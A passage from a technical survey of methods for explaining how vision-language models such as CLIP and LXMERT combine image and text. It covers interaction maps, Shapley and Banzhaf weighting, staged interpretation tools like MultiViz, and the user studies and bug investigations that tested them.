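| The word "cat" and the cat | 1 | 0 |
| The word "cat" and the ball | 0 | 1 |

Removing any single part lowers both models' scores by 1, and every part has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models, so their heatmaps are identical. The models differ only when a word and a region are removed together. The mixed difference for the word "cat" and the cat region is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 in model A and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in model B. An ordinary heatmap made after shortening the caption to "cat" would explain only the model's score for the shortened caption.

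Methods for making word-by-region maps all estimate something like this mixed difference. They differ in how they vary the word and the region.

### Mixed derivatives

The interpretation toolkit *MultiViz* varies both inputs by an infinitesimal amount. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel measures how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Differentiating again with respect to the text measures how fast the pixel's effect changes as the text changes. In an additive model, f = g(x₁) + h(x₂), differentiating by x₁ removes h, and then differentiating by x₂ removes the g term. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is therefore zero, whereas for the product f = x₁x₂ it is 1.

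To make a map, a user picks a word, such as "birds". *MultiViz* differentiates the output with respect to each component of the word's vector, adds up the results, and differentiates this sum with respect to every pixel. In one published example, the resulting derivatives are largest at the pixels that show the birds.

Summing the derivatives over the components of a word's vector can hide an interaction. Suppose the output is (w₁ − w₂)v, where w₁ and w₂ are components of the word's vector and v is a pixel. The derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are v and −v, which sum to zero, so the map would be blank even though the word and the pixel interact.

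According to *MultiViz*, second-order gradients are "necessary and sufficient" to recover cross-modal interactions. It defines a model as having an interaction if the squared mixed derivative, averaged over inputs, is greater than zero. This works for smooth functions because the mixed difference across the four corners of any rectangle is the integral of the mixed derivative over that rectangle. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, so is every mixed difference, and the function is additive.

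It fails for functions with kinks. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and zero on the other. Its mixed derivative is zero on both sides and doesn't exist on the line itself, but continuous inputs almost never land there, so the average squared derivative is zero. Yet the function isn't additive, since its mixed difference between the values −1 and 1 is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.

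Neural networks commonly use ReLU, the function max(0, x). *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) and *SmoothHess* (2023) point out that methods based on second derivatives fail to detect any interaction in networks built from ReLU, because these networks are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Attention layers have nonzero second derivatives because they multiply vectors by weights that also depend on the input. In a model with both kinds of layer, the mixed derivative can detect interactions from attention but miss those that arise at ReLU's kinks.

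Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, which rounds off the kink without requiring the model to be retrained. A larger β makes the bend sharper. For SoftPlus(x₁ + x₂) with β = 10, the mixed derivative is 2.5 at (0, 0) but only about 0.0005 at (0.5, 0.5). With β = 100, it is 25 at the first point and practically zero at the second. The mixed difference between −1 and 1 is much more stable, at 1.86 with β = 10 and 1.99 with β = 100. *H-Sets* (2026), a second-derivative method for image classifiers, still smooths ReLU first, but uses a different approximation that gave less noisy explanations.

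Even a smooth function can have a large interaction and almost no mixed derivative at the input of interest. Janizek et al. give the example of a network that has learned exclusive-or and whose output is flat around each of the four possible inputs. The mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, but the mixed derivative is zero at all four inputs. Their Integrated Hessians method averages second derivatives along the path from a baseline input to the real one, which crosses the region where the output changes, while *MultiViz* uses only the derivative at the input itself.

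### Second-order attributions for CLIP

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, also follow a path from a baseline, but they use the fact that CLIP encodes image and text separately. They start from the mixed difference between the real image a and text b and two blanks, a black image r_a and a row of padding tokens r_b:

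f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

CLIP's score is a dot product, f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b), where g(a) is now the image encoder's vector and h(b) the text encoder's. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the mixed difference equals

[g(a) − g(r_a)] · [h(b) − h(r_b)]

The remaining task is to divide this product among pairs of input features. The first bracket is the total change in the image vector as the black image turns into the real one. Moeller and colleagues follow a straight line between the two images and average the derivative of each vector component k with respect to each image feature i:

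J^a_ki = ∫₀¹ ∂g_k(r_a + α(a − r_a)) / ∂a_i dα

They call this an integrated Jacobian. Multiplying it by the change in each feature, (a − r_a)_i, and summing over i gives exactly g_k(a) − g_k(r_a). The text encoder has its own integrated Jacobian, J^b. Together they give a value for image feature i and text feature j:

A_ij = Σ_k (a − r_a)_i J^a_ki J^b_kj (b − r_b)_j

Summing over all the features of a patch and all the features of a word gives one value per patch and word. For example, suppose the cat's patch moves the image vector by (2, 0) and the ball's patch by (0, 2), while the word "cat" moves the text vector by (1, −0.5) and "ball" by (−0.5, 1). The map contains the dot products:

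| | Cat's patch | Ball's patch |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 2 | −1 |
| "ball" | −1 | 2 |

The entries sum to 2, which is also the dot product of the total changes, (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5).

The formula needs only first derivatives because no input feature enters both encoders. The interaction therefore doesn't vanish with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The same condition limits the method to dual encoders. In LXMERT or LLaVA, image and text mix before the output, so the integrals no longer separate.

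The method makes two approximations. The first replaces the integral with a sum over 50 steps, and its error shrinks as the number of steps grows. The second is in how the map is interpreted. Moeller and colleagues assume that all three scores involving a blank are close to zero, so that the map's entries add up to CLIP's score. If that assumption is false, adding steps doesn't help. Suppose the real pair scores 0.30, the black image scores 0.20 with the caption, the photograph scores 0.18 with the padding, and the two blanks score 0.17 together. The map then sums to 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.09, which measures the interaction relative to the blanks but is less than a third of the real pair's score.

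### The same formula as EMAP

For a dot product, EMAP's interaction has the same form. Let ḡ be the mean image vector in a dataset and h̄ the mean text vector. The average score of text b over all images is ḡ · h(b), the average score of image a over all texts is g(a) · h̄, and the grand mean is ḡ · h̄. Subtracting the two averages from the score and adding the grand mean gives

r(b, a) = [g(a) − ḡ] · [h(b) − h̄]

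The only difference is that EMAP uses dataset means instead of the vectors of the blanks. It can therefore subtract the two means and compare only the original pairs of CLIP's vectors, rather than all N² pairs.

The choice of reference can change both the sign and the size of an interaction. A patch may match a word better than a black patch does but worse than the patch at the same position in an average photograph. If we replaced the blanks with images and texts from the dataset and averaged the resulting maps, the entries would add up to EMAP's interaction. This would connect EMAP's projection to particular words and regions, but it would require many more integrals than using a single pair of blanks.

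### How well CLIP's maps match objects

Moeller and colleagues tested whether their map links the name of an object to the object itself. They used captioned photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects, and selected objects with no others of their kind in the picture. The table shows how often the patch with the highest value for an object's name lay inside that object's box. The two models are OpenAI's original CLIP and a reimplementation trained on LAION, a public web dataset.

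| Model | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as released | 79.0% | 72.1% |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned | 82.9% | 79.0% |
| LAION, as released | 63.3% | 52.0% |
| LAION, fine-tuned | 83.2% | 61.8% |

Interaction-CAM scored 54.6% on COCO with OpenAI's model, the highest of the four rival methods. It amounts to the same formula with a single integration step and zeros as the baseline. A high score requires both a model that matches words to the right regions and a method that detects those matches, so a low score doesn't show which of the two failed.

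Fine-tuning used the training split of each dataset and CLIP's usual matching objective, without bounding boxes. The attribution method stayed the same, so the LAION model's 20-point gain on COCO suggests that the model itself had learned better matches. Moeller and colleagues conclude that these models generalize less well beyond their original training data than their size might suggest.

Results also varied by object. For the LAION model before fine-tuning, an average of 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the box, compared with 7% for "snowboard". Cell phones and baseball bats also scored low. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which favors large objects. If attribution were spread evenly over the image, a sheep that fills 40% of it would score 40%, and a snowboard that fills 2% would score 2%. Size cannot explain why most classes improved after fine-tuning,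 since the objects were the same.

When a photograph and its caption contained two different objects, the value for a word and the object it names was positive in 97.1% of cases. The value for a word and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO. Moeller and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP actively penalizes mismatches. However, the values are measured against a black image and padding, so a negative value means the pair lowers the score compared with those blanks.

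A test that replaces one object in each caption with a plausible wrong one depends less on the sign. In 100 hand-made COCO examples, CLIP's score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the value linking the replaced word to the object's box. With automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the value in 74.1%.

They also examined around 200 failures for each of three models, meaning cases where less than 20% of the positive attribution was inside the box. About half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. Some of these maps may describe the model accurately. If CLIP uses the court to recognize a tennis racket, a faithful map should highlight the court, even though it lies outside the racket's box.

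A value's location is also less exact than it appears on the map. To save computation, Moeller and colleagues attribute the score to vectors near the end of each encoder instead of to the original pixels and words. By then, the vector at a patch's position already contains information from other patches.

### Masking one patch and one word

*MultiSHAP* takes a third approach, which needs only the model's score. It treats every patch and every word as a player and estimates the Shapley interaction index for each patch-word pair. It masks them the same way MM-SHAP does.

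With 49 patches and 10 words, the index for each pair averages over 2⁵⁷ subsets of the other parts, so *MultiSHAP* samples 32 to 128 of them. The number of model runs still grows with the product of subsets, patches and words, which is about 63,000 here with 128 subsets. On a laptop, one explanation took 17.5 seconds with 32 subsets and 70 seconds with 128.

One example uses CLIP's scores for a photograph of a baby holding a banana. With the correct caption, 57% of the total absolute interaction was positive, compared with 47% for a caption about a watermelon in the other hand. In the second caption, the word "watermelon" had negative interactions with the banana.

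*MultiSHAP* calls this percentage the synergy ratio, although it isn't synergy in the information-theoretic sense. Averaged over 500 examples, it was 52% for each of two question-answering datasets, 56% for caption matching on COCO and 54% on Flickr30k. Figures this close to 50% are hard to interpret, because random errors around zero would also be positive about half the time.

A negative interaction means only that two parts add less together than they do separately. When a model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", the word "white" had negative interactions with the white dog. *MultiSHAP* describes this as a useful filtering of misleading evidence. That is possible, but a negative interaction can also indicate redundancy, as when either part would have been enough, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes.

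### Shapley and Banzhaf weights

The mixed difference for a patch and a word depends on what else is visible, so any single value for the pair has to be an average. The Shapley interaction index gives every subset size the same total weight. With n players, the size can be anything from 0 to n − 2, and a subset S of the other players has the weight

|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every subset the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻², which is like tossing a coin to decide whether each other part is visible. The weighted version uses a biased coin that shows each part with probability p. A subset's weight is then

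p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − 2 − |S|)

Suppose the word "table" and the table in the photograph have a mixed difference of 1 if the words "made" and "of" are both visible, and 0 otherwise. The weighted Banzhaf interaction is then p², the chance that both words are visible. That is 0.09 for p = 0.3, 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.49 for p = 0.7. The Shapley interaction is 1/3, the average of p² over p from 0 to 1. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that averaging the weighted Banzhaf interaction evenly over p always gives the Shapley interaction.

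*TN-SHAP-G* expresses the same average as an integral of a mixed derivative. If each part is visible with some probability, the expected output is a smooth function of those probabilities, even for a network with ReLUs. When all other parts are visible with probability p, the mixed derivative of this function for two parts is their weighted Banzhaf interaction. The Shapley interaction is the integral of this derivative as p goes from 0, where everything is hidden, to 1, where everything is visible, much as Moeller and colleagues integrate from a black image to the real one.

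*MultiSHAP* appears to mix up the two indices. Its definition uses halved Shapley weights, but its printed algorithm draws subsets uniformly from all subsets, which gives Banzhaf weights. The text also mentions stratifying the sample by subset size, which could bring the weights closer to Shapley's, but the algorithm has no such step. With 59 players, Shapley weighting puts about a fifth of the weight on subsets where fewer than 12 of the 57 players outside the pair are visible, while uniform sampling almost never draws such a subset.

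### FIxLIP

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, chose Banzhaf weights deliberately. Their method, FIxLIP, approximates a dual encoder's score for any set M of visible patches and words with a simpler function:

ν(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij

The first sum runs over the visible parts and the second over all pairs of visible parts, including pairs of patches and pairs of words. FIxLIP fits the coefficients by least squares, weighting each masked input by its probability under the biased coin. The pair coefficients e_ij are then the weighted Banzhaf interactions.

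The same fit shows why an ordinary heatmap can't identify which words a part of the image interacts with. Baniecki and colleagues prove that a part's single-number attribution is e_i + p Σ_j e_ij, its own effect plus p times the sum of all its interactions. The individual interactions can't be recovered from that sum.

FIxLIP uses Banzhaf weights instead of Shapley weights for two reasons. First, an image with nearly all its patches hidden is unrecognizable and unlike anything in the training data. Shapley weights always include such images, while Banzhaf weights with a high p largely avoid them. Second, Banzhaf weights make the computation faster because the image and text masks are independent, so FIxLIP can draw them separately. If it encodes 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts, it can compare every image with every text and get a million scores. Shapley weights depend on the total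 number of visible parts, and nobody has shown that they can be separated in this way.

A million scores of this kind are less informative than a million independent ones because they reuse the same masks. Baniecki and colleagues' bound on the variance implies that, in the worst case, they could be only as informative as about 500 independent scores for measuring how well a given set of coefficients fits. In practice, the shortcut made the model's computations more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about 5 times faster.

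Large images need a further shortcut, since 196 patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP can either keep only the 5,880 patch-token pairs or first select the 72 patches and tokens with the largest individual attributions, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This selection could miss a patch or token that has little effect on average but interacts strongly with one word.

### Insertion, deletion and pointing

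Baniecki and colleagues extended a standard test to interactions. For each number of visible parts, they used each explanation to predict which set of parts would score highest and which would score lowest. They then measured the model's actual scores on both sets and plotted them as two curves. A larger area between the curves means the explanation better predicts the effects of removing parts.

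On 1,000 COCO pairs, FIxLIP beat two ordinary heatmap methods and Moeller and colleagues' map. It did better with p = 0.7 when less than half the input was missing, and with p = 0.3 when more was missing. Some of the sets FIxLIP chose scored higher than the complete image and caption.

The test suits FIxLIP because FIxLIP fits its coefficients to scores for inputs masked in the same way. Moeller and colleagues' map has no values for single parts or for pairs within one modality, and Baniecki and colleagues themselves suggest that this is why it ranked the sets poorly. The result shows that cross-modal pairs are not enough to predict the whole score, but it does not show that the map matches words to the wrong regions.

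Their pointing test is closer to that question. They combined four photographs, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into one image and used one to four of the names as the text. A positive interaction counts as correct if the name matches the photograph, and a negative one if it doesn't. The score is the correct share of the total absolute interaction. These are the results for CLIP, averaged over 500 inputs:

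| Method | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (ordinary heatmap) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Ordinary heatmaps score low almost entirely because of their form. If every word has the same map with only positive values, and the map highlights all the named photographs equally, then the correct share is at most one half for two names, one third for three and one quarter for four. Grad-ECLIP's scores are very close to these limits, so they provide little information about its quality as a heatmap.

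Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random explanation. For methods with positive and negative values, 0.5 is a fairer chance level, because a map with random signs would be right half the time. Both interaction methods still score far above 0.5. Moeller and colleagues' map is better with two or more names, and FIxLIP is better with one. The test used only ten kinds of object in artificial collages, so it doesn't show how the two would compare on ordinary photographs with full captions.

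The maps can also reveal matches that a test with boxes would miss. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the written word "dollar". The model gave the right caption a high score partly because the two words happen to be spelled alike.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in what they count as an interaction:

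| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Baseline | Pairs within one modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiViz* derivative | Gradients | One second-order gradient per word | None | No |
| Moeller and colleagues | Gradients of two separate encoders | 50 steps through each encoder | Black image, padding | No |
| *MultiSHAP* | Scores | Runs grow with subsets × patches × words | Zeroed patches, mask tokens | No |
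| FIxLIP | Scores; separate encoders for the fast version | Up to about 2 million scores | Patches set to zero after normalization, hidden words | Yes |

Gradient methods avoid the large number of masked inputs, but they can need a lot of memory. When Baniecki and colleagues ran Moeller and colleagues' code on a version of CLIP with 196 patches, the code ran out of memory for captions of more than 24 tokens. Masking methods now need less computation than they used to. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) fits decision trees to a sample of the model's scores and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. It then estimates what the trees missed, but only when there are enough samples for the correction to help. An explanation of SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder, took 2,048 model calls.

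Pairs within one modality matter when words change each other's meaning. Janizek and colleagues show this in "this movie was not bad", where a language model had learned a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". In a caption, such a pair could also change how a word matches the picture, which would be a three-way interaction that none of these maps shows separately. Baniecki and colleagues found a possible example in a photograph of a sign, where two patches with parts of the word "town" interacted strongly with each other and with "town" in the caption.

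For models that generate text, Yuan and colleagues' VTRACE also computes a value for every pair of tokens, but these values are not cross-modal interactions. VTRACE takes what one token adds to another token's internal vector, subtracts the average for tokens of the same modality, measures how well the remainder aligns with the total update to that vector, and keeps only positive values. A large value between a patch and a word means that information from the patch helped to update the word's vector. This can happen even if the patch would have the same effect on the output whatever the word was.

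## What do staged interpretation pipelines show, and do they help people?

A heatmap or an interaction map explains one output. Someone who wants to know why a model keeps making the same kind of mistake also needs to find other examples of it. Staged tools combine several kinds of explanation in one interface, so a user can move from a single answer to the model's internal features and then to other examples.

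*M2Lens* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) is an early tool of this kind for models that judge a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and facial expression. It estimates a Shapley value for each input feature, sums the values by modality, and sorts predictions into types. In "dominance", one modality determines whether the prediction is positive or negative. In "complement", modalities push the prediction in the same direction, and in "conflict", they push it in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues call these types interactions, but an additive model can produce all of them. If a smile always adds 1 to the score and a sad sentence always subtracts 0.8, the two conflict without any cross-modal interaction.

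The user starts with a summary of all predictions, selects a group, and narrows it down to single clips. One language researcher began with text-dominated predictions that had large errors, traced many of them to the word "not", and found that the model treated "not" and "bad" in the same sentence as two separate negative signs. Another found that a simpler model gave "fantastic" and "excellent" the same small positive values as every other word, which suggested it had learned nothing about sentiment from the text. Three experts tried the tool for 50 minutes each and praised it. Wang and colleagues did not compare them with people without the tool or test the experts' proposed fixes.

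### The four stages of MultiViz

*MultiViz*, which Liang and colleagues released in 2022 and revised in 2023, covers more kinds of data and looks further inside the model. Suppose a user wants to know why a model answered "glass" to "What is the table made of?", for the earlier photograph of a glass table with a wine glass on it. The tool has four stages:

1. For unimodal importance, it uses gradients, LIME or Shapley values to highlight parts of each input. Here these might be the table and the wine glass in the photograph, and "table" and "made" in the question.
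2. For cross-modal interactions, it uses EMAP, DIME or second derivatives. A map for the word "table" might highlight the table but not the wine glass.
3. For internal features, it examines the numbers in the network's last layer before the answer. It shows which words and regions activate a feature in this example, then retrieves the examples from the whole dataset that activate it most. If these all ask what a counter, a countertop or a wall is made of, the feature probably responds to questions about material.
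4. For prediction, it shows which features count most towards "glass" and how much weight each one has.

The weights in the last stage come from a sparse linear model. Let Z be a table with a row for each of N examples and a column for each feature, and let y contain the labels, such as 1 where the answer is "glass" and 0 elsewhere. The tool chooses the weights β that minimize

(1/2N) ‖Zβ − y‖² + λ₁ Σ|β_j| + λ₂ Σβ_j²

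The first term measures how badly the weighted features predict the labels. The λ₁ term sets many weights to exactly zero, and the λ₂ term shrinks the rest. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, a feature's weight depends only on c, the average product of the feature and the label. The weight is zero if |c| is at most λ₁. Otherwise, the weight is c moved towards zero by λ₁ and then divided by 1 + 2λ₂. With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.25, features with c equal to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.08 get weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0. The interface displays the five features with the highest weights.

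Because this last step is linear, a logit's cross-modal interaction is the weighted sum of the features' interactions. Suppose a material feature has a weight of 2. When the question is about the table's material, the feature is 1.5 for the glass table and −0.5 for the wooden one. When the question is what is on the table, it is 0 for both. A second feature, for the wine glass, has a weight of 1 and is always 1. The weighted features add up to the earlier logits of 4, 0, 1 and 1. By EMAP's formula, the material feature has an interaction of 0.5 for the original pair. Multiplying this by the feature's weight gives 1, which is the logit's whole interaction.

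In a real model, the sparse fit discards features that the model's last layer uses. If a discarded feature carried part of the interaction, the explanation would omit that part.

### Can people predict the model's answer?

Liang and colleagues tested whether people who saw only the explanations could work out what the model had answered, whether or not it was right. For each dataset, they divided 15 people with some knowledge of machine learning into five groups of three. Each group saw one stage more than the group before, with the two parts of the feature stage counted separately. Participants judged 20 examples each, using a multiple-choice answer sheet. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions and the standard deviation between participants:

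| What participants saw | VQA 2.0 | Movie genres (MM-IMDb) | Sentiment (CMU-MOSEI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimodal importance | 55.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 13.2 | 71.7 ± 17.6 |
| … plus cross-modal interactions | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 53.3 ± 7.6 | 76.7 ± 10.4 |
| … plus what activates features here | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 56.7 ± 7.6 | 78.3 ± 2.9 |
| … plus other examples that activate them | 71.7 ± 15.3 | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
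| … plus prediction weights | 81.7 ± 2.9 | 65.0 ± 5.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

With 20 examples, every score is a multiple of 5, so the averages and standard deviations reveal most of the individual scores. On VQA 2.0, the participants with the full tool scored 80, 80 and 85, while those with only unimodal importance all scored 55. If the tool made no difference, all three people with the full tool would outscore the other three one time in 20. The overall gain on VQA 2.0 is therefore believable, though not certain.

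Most of the differences from adding a single stage are not reliable. The group that saw everything except the prediction weights scored 55, 75 and 85 on VQA 2.0, so one member did as well as anyone with the full tool. The group that also saw what activates the features in the current example had a lower average than the group before it. The three participants who saw only unimodal importance and cross-modal interactions all scored above 55, but only by one to three questions. That study used DIME for the interaction stage, so it provides no evidence about the second-derivative maps. For movie genres, the scores of the first and last groups overlap.

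The clearest improvement from one group to the next was in the sentiment task. The three participants in the last group that did not see other examples activating the same features scored 75, 80 and 80, while the three in the next group, who did see them, all scored 100. Participants also said in interviews that these examples were particularly useful. In a larger check on 100 items, accuracy was 80%, close to the full tool's result on VQA 2.0.

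A high score doesn't show that the explanations describe how the model works, because the tool computes them for the answer the model gave. If the features behind "glass" retrieve many photographs of glass objects, a participant can guess "glass" without learning how the model used the question. A tool that only showed other examples with the same predicted answer might lead to equally high scores.

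Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people by asking them to predict the model's answers to new questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of text-only models, 28 participants predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions before and after seeing its own explanation. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

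### Naming features and sorting errors

That gap between confidence and accuracy matters for the other *MultiViz* studies, which had no correct answers to compare with. In one, 15 people in three groups of five described what each of 12 internal features of a VQA model responded to. The first group saw only what activated a feature in a single example. The second also saw the dataset examples that activated it most, and the third saw those examples with the relevant words and regions highlighted.

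Confidence and agreement were highest in the third group, whose five members agreed completely on seven of the 12 features. To measure agreement, Liang and colleagues sorted all 180 descriptions by hand into 29 concepts, treating "t-shirts" and "things to wear" as the same answer. The highlighting can show what several photographs have in common. For a feature that responds to people holding sports equipment, it marked the equipment and not the ground beneath them.

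As with DIME's annotators, agreement doesn't show that a name is right. The examples shown are those that activate the feature most, and the feature might respond more weakly to something else. A stricter test would use the name to predict how strongly the feature responds to new examples.

In the error study, ten people sorted a model's wrong answers on VQA and CLEVR by cause. The model could have failed to recognize something in one modality, failed to connect the right word and region, or done both correctly but still answered wrong. Half the participants used the tool, and the rest saw only the example, the correct answer and the model's answer. The tool users sorted the errors more consistently.

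Participants sorted 23 of LXMERT's errors into three categories, assigning an average of 8.8 to recognition, 6.8 to aligning words with image regions, and 7.4 to the final prediction. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from basic recognition and alignment, not from high-level reasoning. Those two categories contain 68% of the errors, but random sorting would put about 67% in any two of the three categories, so the counts give no reason to single out either basic recognition and alignment or high-level reasoning as the cause.

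### The model that confused blue

The best evidence that the tool is useful comes from its use in finding a bug. Liang and colleagues took a pretrained LXMERT, fine-tuned on VQA 2.0, and selected the five last-layer features that were most active on questions the model answered wrongly. Using the tool, participants found that two of the five consistently responded to questions about color. Color questions are common in VQA 2.0, so this finding alone only suggested where to look for the bug.

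The next step was to count errors by color. Among examples where either the correct answer or the model's answer was "blue", the model was right in 5.5%. The errors in this group made up 8.8% of all its errors. The 5.5% is lower than the model's accuracy on blue objects alone, because the group also includes the times when it wrongly answered "blue". If the model missed blue objects as often as it wrongly answered "blue", it recognized only about one blue object in ten.

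The cause was in the code that prepared images for LXMERT's object detector, in a widely used implementation from Hugging Face. The code changed the order of each pixel's color values from red, green, blue to blue, green, red, so the detector received red objects as blue and blue objects as red. A model trained on swapped images would have learned to name the colors correctly, so the swap must have been introduced after at least part of the training.

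According to Liang and colleagues, the tool isolated the error at the prediction stage, because the model often found the right object and connected it with the right word. The swap actually happened at the start of unimodal perception, before the detector received the image. The maps showed where the model found its evidence, which was often the right place, but not what color the model had received there.

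The feature stage helped most, by drawing attention to color. Counting errors then narrowed the problem to blue, and reading the code revealed the cause. A table of correct colors against predicted colors might have exposed the problem sooner, because swapping the channels has a distinctive effect. It turns blue into red and red into blue but leaves green, white and black unchanged. The advantage of the feature stage is that nobody has to suspect color beforehand.

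### Was the information encoded at all?

A more direct way to locate such errors is to test whether the model's image vectors contain the right answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two generative models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions about color, material and shape. In both models the image comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the vectors at the image positions contain no information from the question.

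At each layer, the method applies the language model's output step to these vectors, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. For a red traffic light, the score is the fraction of other color words that rank below "red", so outranking three of four alternatives gives 0.75. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers and decides whether the vectors contain evidence for the correct color. A second classifier checks whether the model has located the object.

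By this measure, LLaVA had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of its errors and Qwen in 70.0%. Since the classifiers make mistakes too, Veikherman and colleagues also calculate a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with encoded evidence, and P the share in which the classifiers find none. They add noise to the object in each photograph and measure how often the classifiers then find no evidence. Call this rate q. They assume that the classifiers find nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing. P must then be at least q(1 − μ), which gives

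μ ≥ 1 − P/q

For LLaVA, P is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies a q of about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. The assumption is plausible because the noise was chosen to leave the object recognizable, but nobody can check it directly without knowing which errors lack evidence.

An intervention that made the text tokens attend more to the object supports the distinction. It corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. Most errors remained in both groups, so attending more to the object is often not enough to correct them.

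These results do not contradict the participants who blamed recognition for 8.8 of LXMERT's 23 errors, because the models, questions and definitions of a recognition error differ. But the method would probably have located the color bug better. In a model of LLaVA's type with swapped color channels, the vectors for a blue car should favor "red", so the classifier would show that the evidence for "blue" was missing.

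### Tools for models that write text

*MultiViz* works best with a moderate number of possible answers. VQA 2.0 has more than 3,000, which makes it hard to find related examples for each answer. With only "yes" and "no", the features behind the two answers overlap too much to interpret. The tool also needs gradients, and its users needed a training video before each session.

Its most serious limit today is that the four stages don't fit text generation. A model that writes "The table is made of glass" makes a new prediction for every token, choosing from a vocabulary of many thousands, and each prediction depends on the words already written. No single set of final-layer features therefore explains the whole answer.

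Later tools mostly take over one part of the job. EAGLE, Chen and colleagues' method for ranking image regions, lets a user select a sentence, word or token to explain. For a caption about a cat on a banana tree, the user can ask separately which regions led to "cat" and which to "bananas". If the model mentions an object that isn't there, EAGLE looks for the fewest regions whose removal corrects the mistake. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, EAGLE needs 18 gigabytes of graphics memory for a caption, compared with 97 for a gradient method. However, it takes about seven times as long, which is a drawback in an interactive tool.

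An explanation needs to account separately for the text the model has already written. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) divides the score of a generated word among the video, the audio, the prompt and the earlier output, and displays the results on the frames, the sound wave and the words. VTRACE also includes indirect effects. If an image patch led the model to write "transparent" in its reasoning, and that word led it to answer "glass", Yuan and colleagues credit the patch with part of the answer even if it had no direct effect.

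Circuit tracing is the successor to the feature stage. Researchers train an additional network, called a transcoder, to imitate one layer of the model using a few active features at a time. They then graph how features in one layer influence features in later layers and the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied this to Google's Gemma 3 on tasks such as counting, question answering and captioning. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that nouns and adjectives in captions depended on a few image regions.

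A graph like this covers the whole network, while the older tool examined only the last layer, but the graph is harder to read. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that many visual features are nearly identical and that the method requires a lot of computation. It also reports that attention maps sometimes fail to show what a visual feature responds to, so naming features remains a problem.

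A tool in *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) draws a simpler graph, in which two image patches are connected if one attends strongly to the other. Patches relevant to the question had 13.1% of the connections when the model answered correctly and 4.2% when it didn't. This difference might help people spot errors, though part of it could come from small objects, which cover few patches and are harder to recognize. In models that place the image before the question, the graph would be the same for every question about a photograph, so it can't show how the question affects the model.

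Other software is more modest. VLM-Lens, presented in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025), extracts the output of any layer from 16 open models and their variants through a common interface, so researchers don't have to write new code for each model. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) comes with a small app that shows which pixels of a chart relate to each word of a question.

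Tests with users are still small. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), 17 people judged a model's answers to questions about documents. The model highlights its evidence and draws a rectangle around the place where it found the answer. Participants recognized 88% of the correct answers and 91% of the incorrect ones, and rated the rectangle 6 out of 7 as an aid to checking. Answers are easier to check with documents than with photographs because a person can read the text in the rectangle and compare it with the question. They can catch a wrong answer this way without knowing how the model combined the text with the question.

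## How much information is shared, unique to one modality, or available only jointly?

The methods described so far explain the outputs of a trained model. Partial information decomposition (PID) can also describe a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it. From many examples, each with an image, a text and a correct answer, it estimates how much information about the answer the image and the text each contain, and how much of that information they share.

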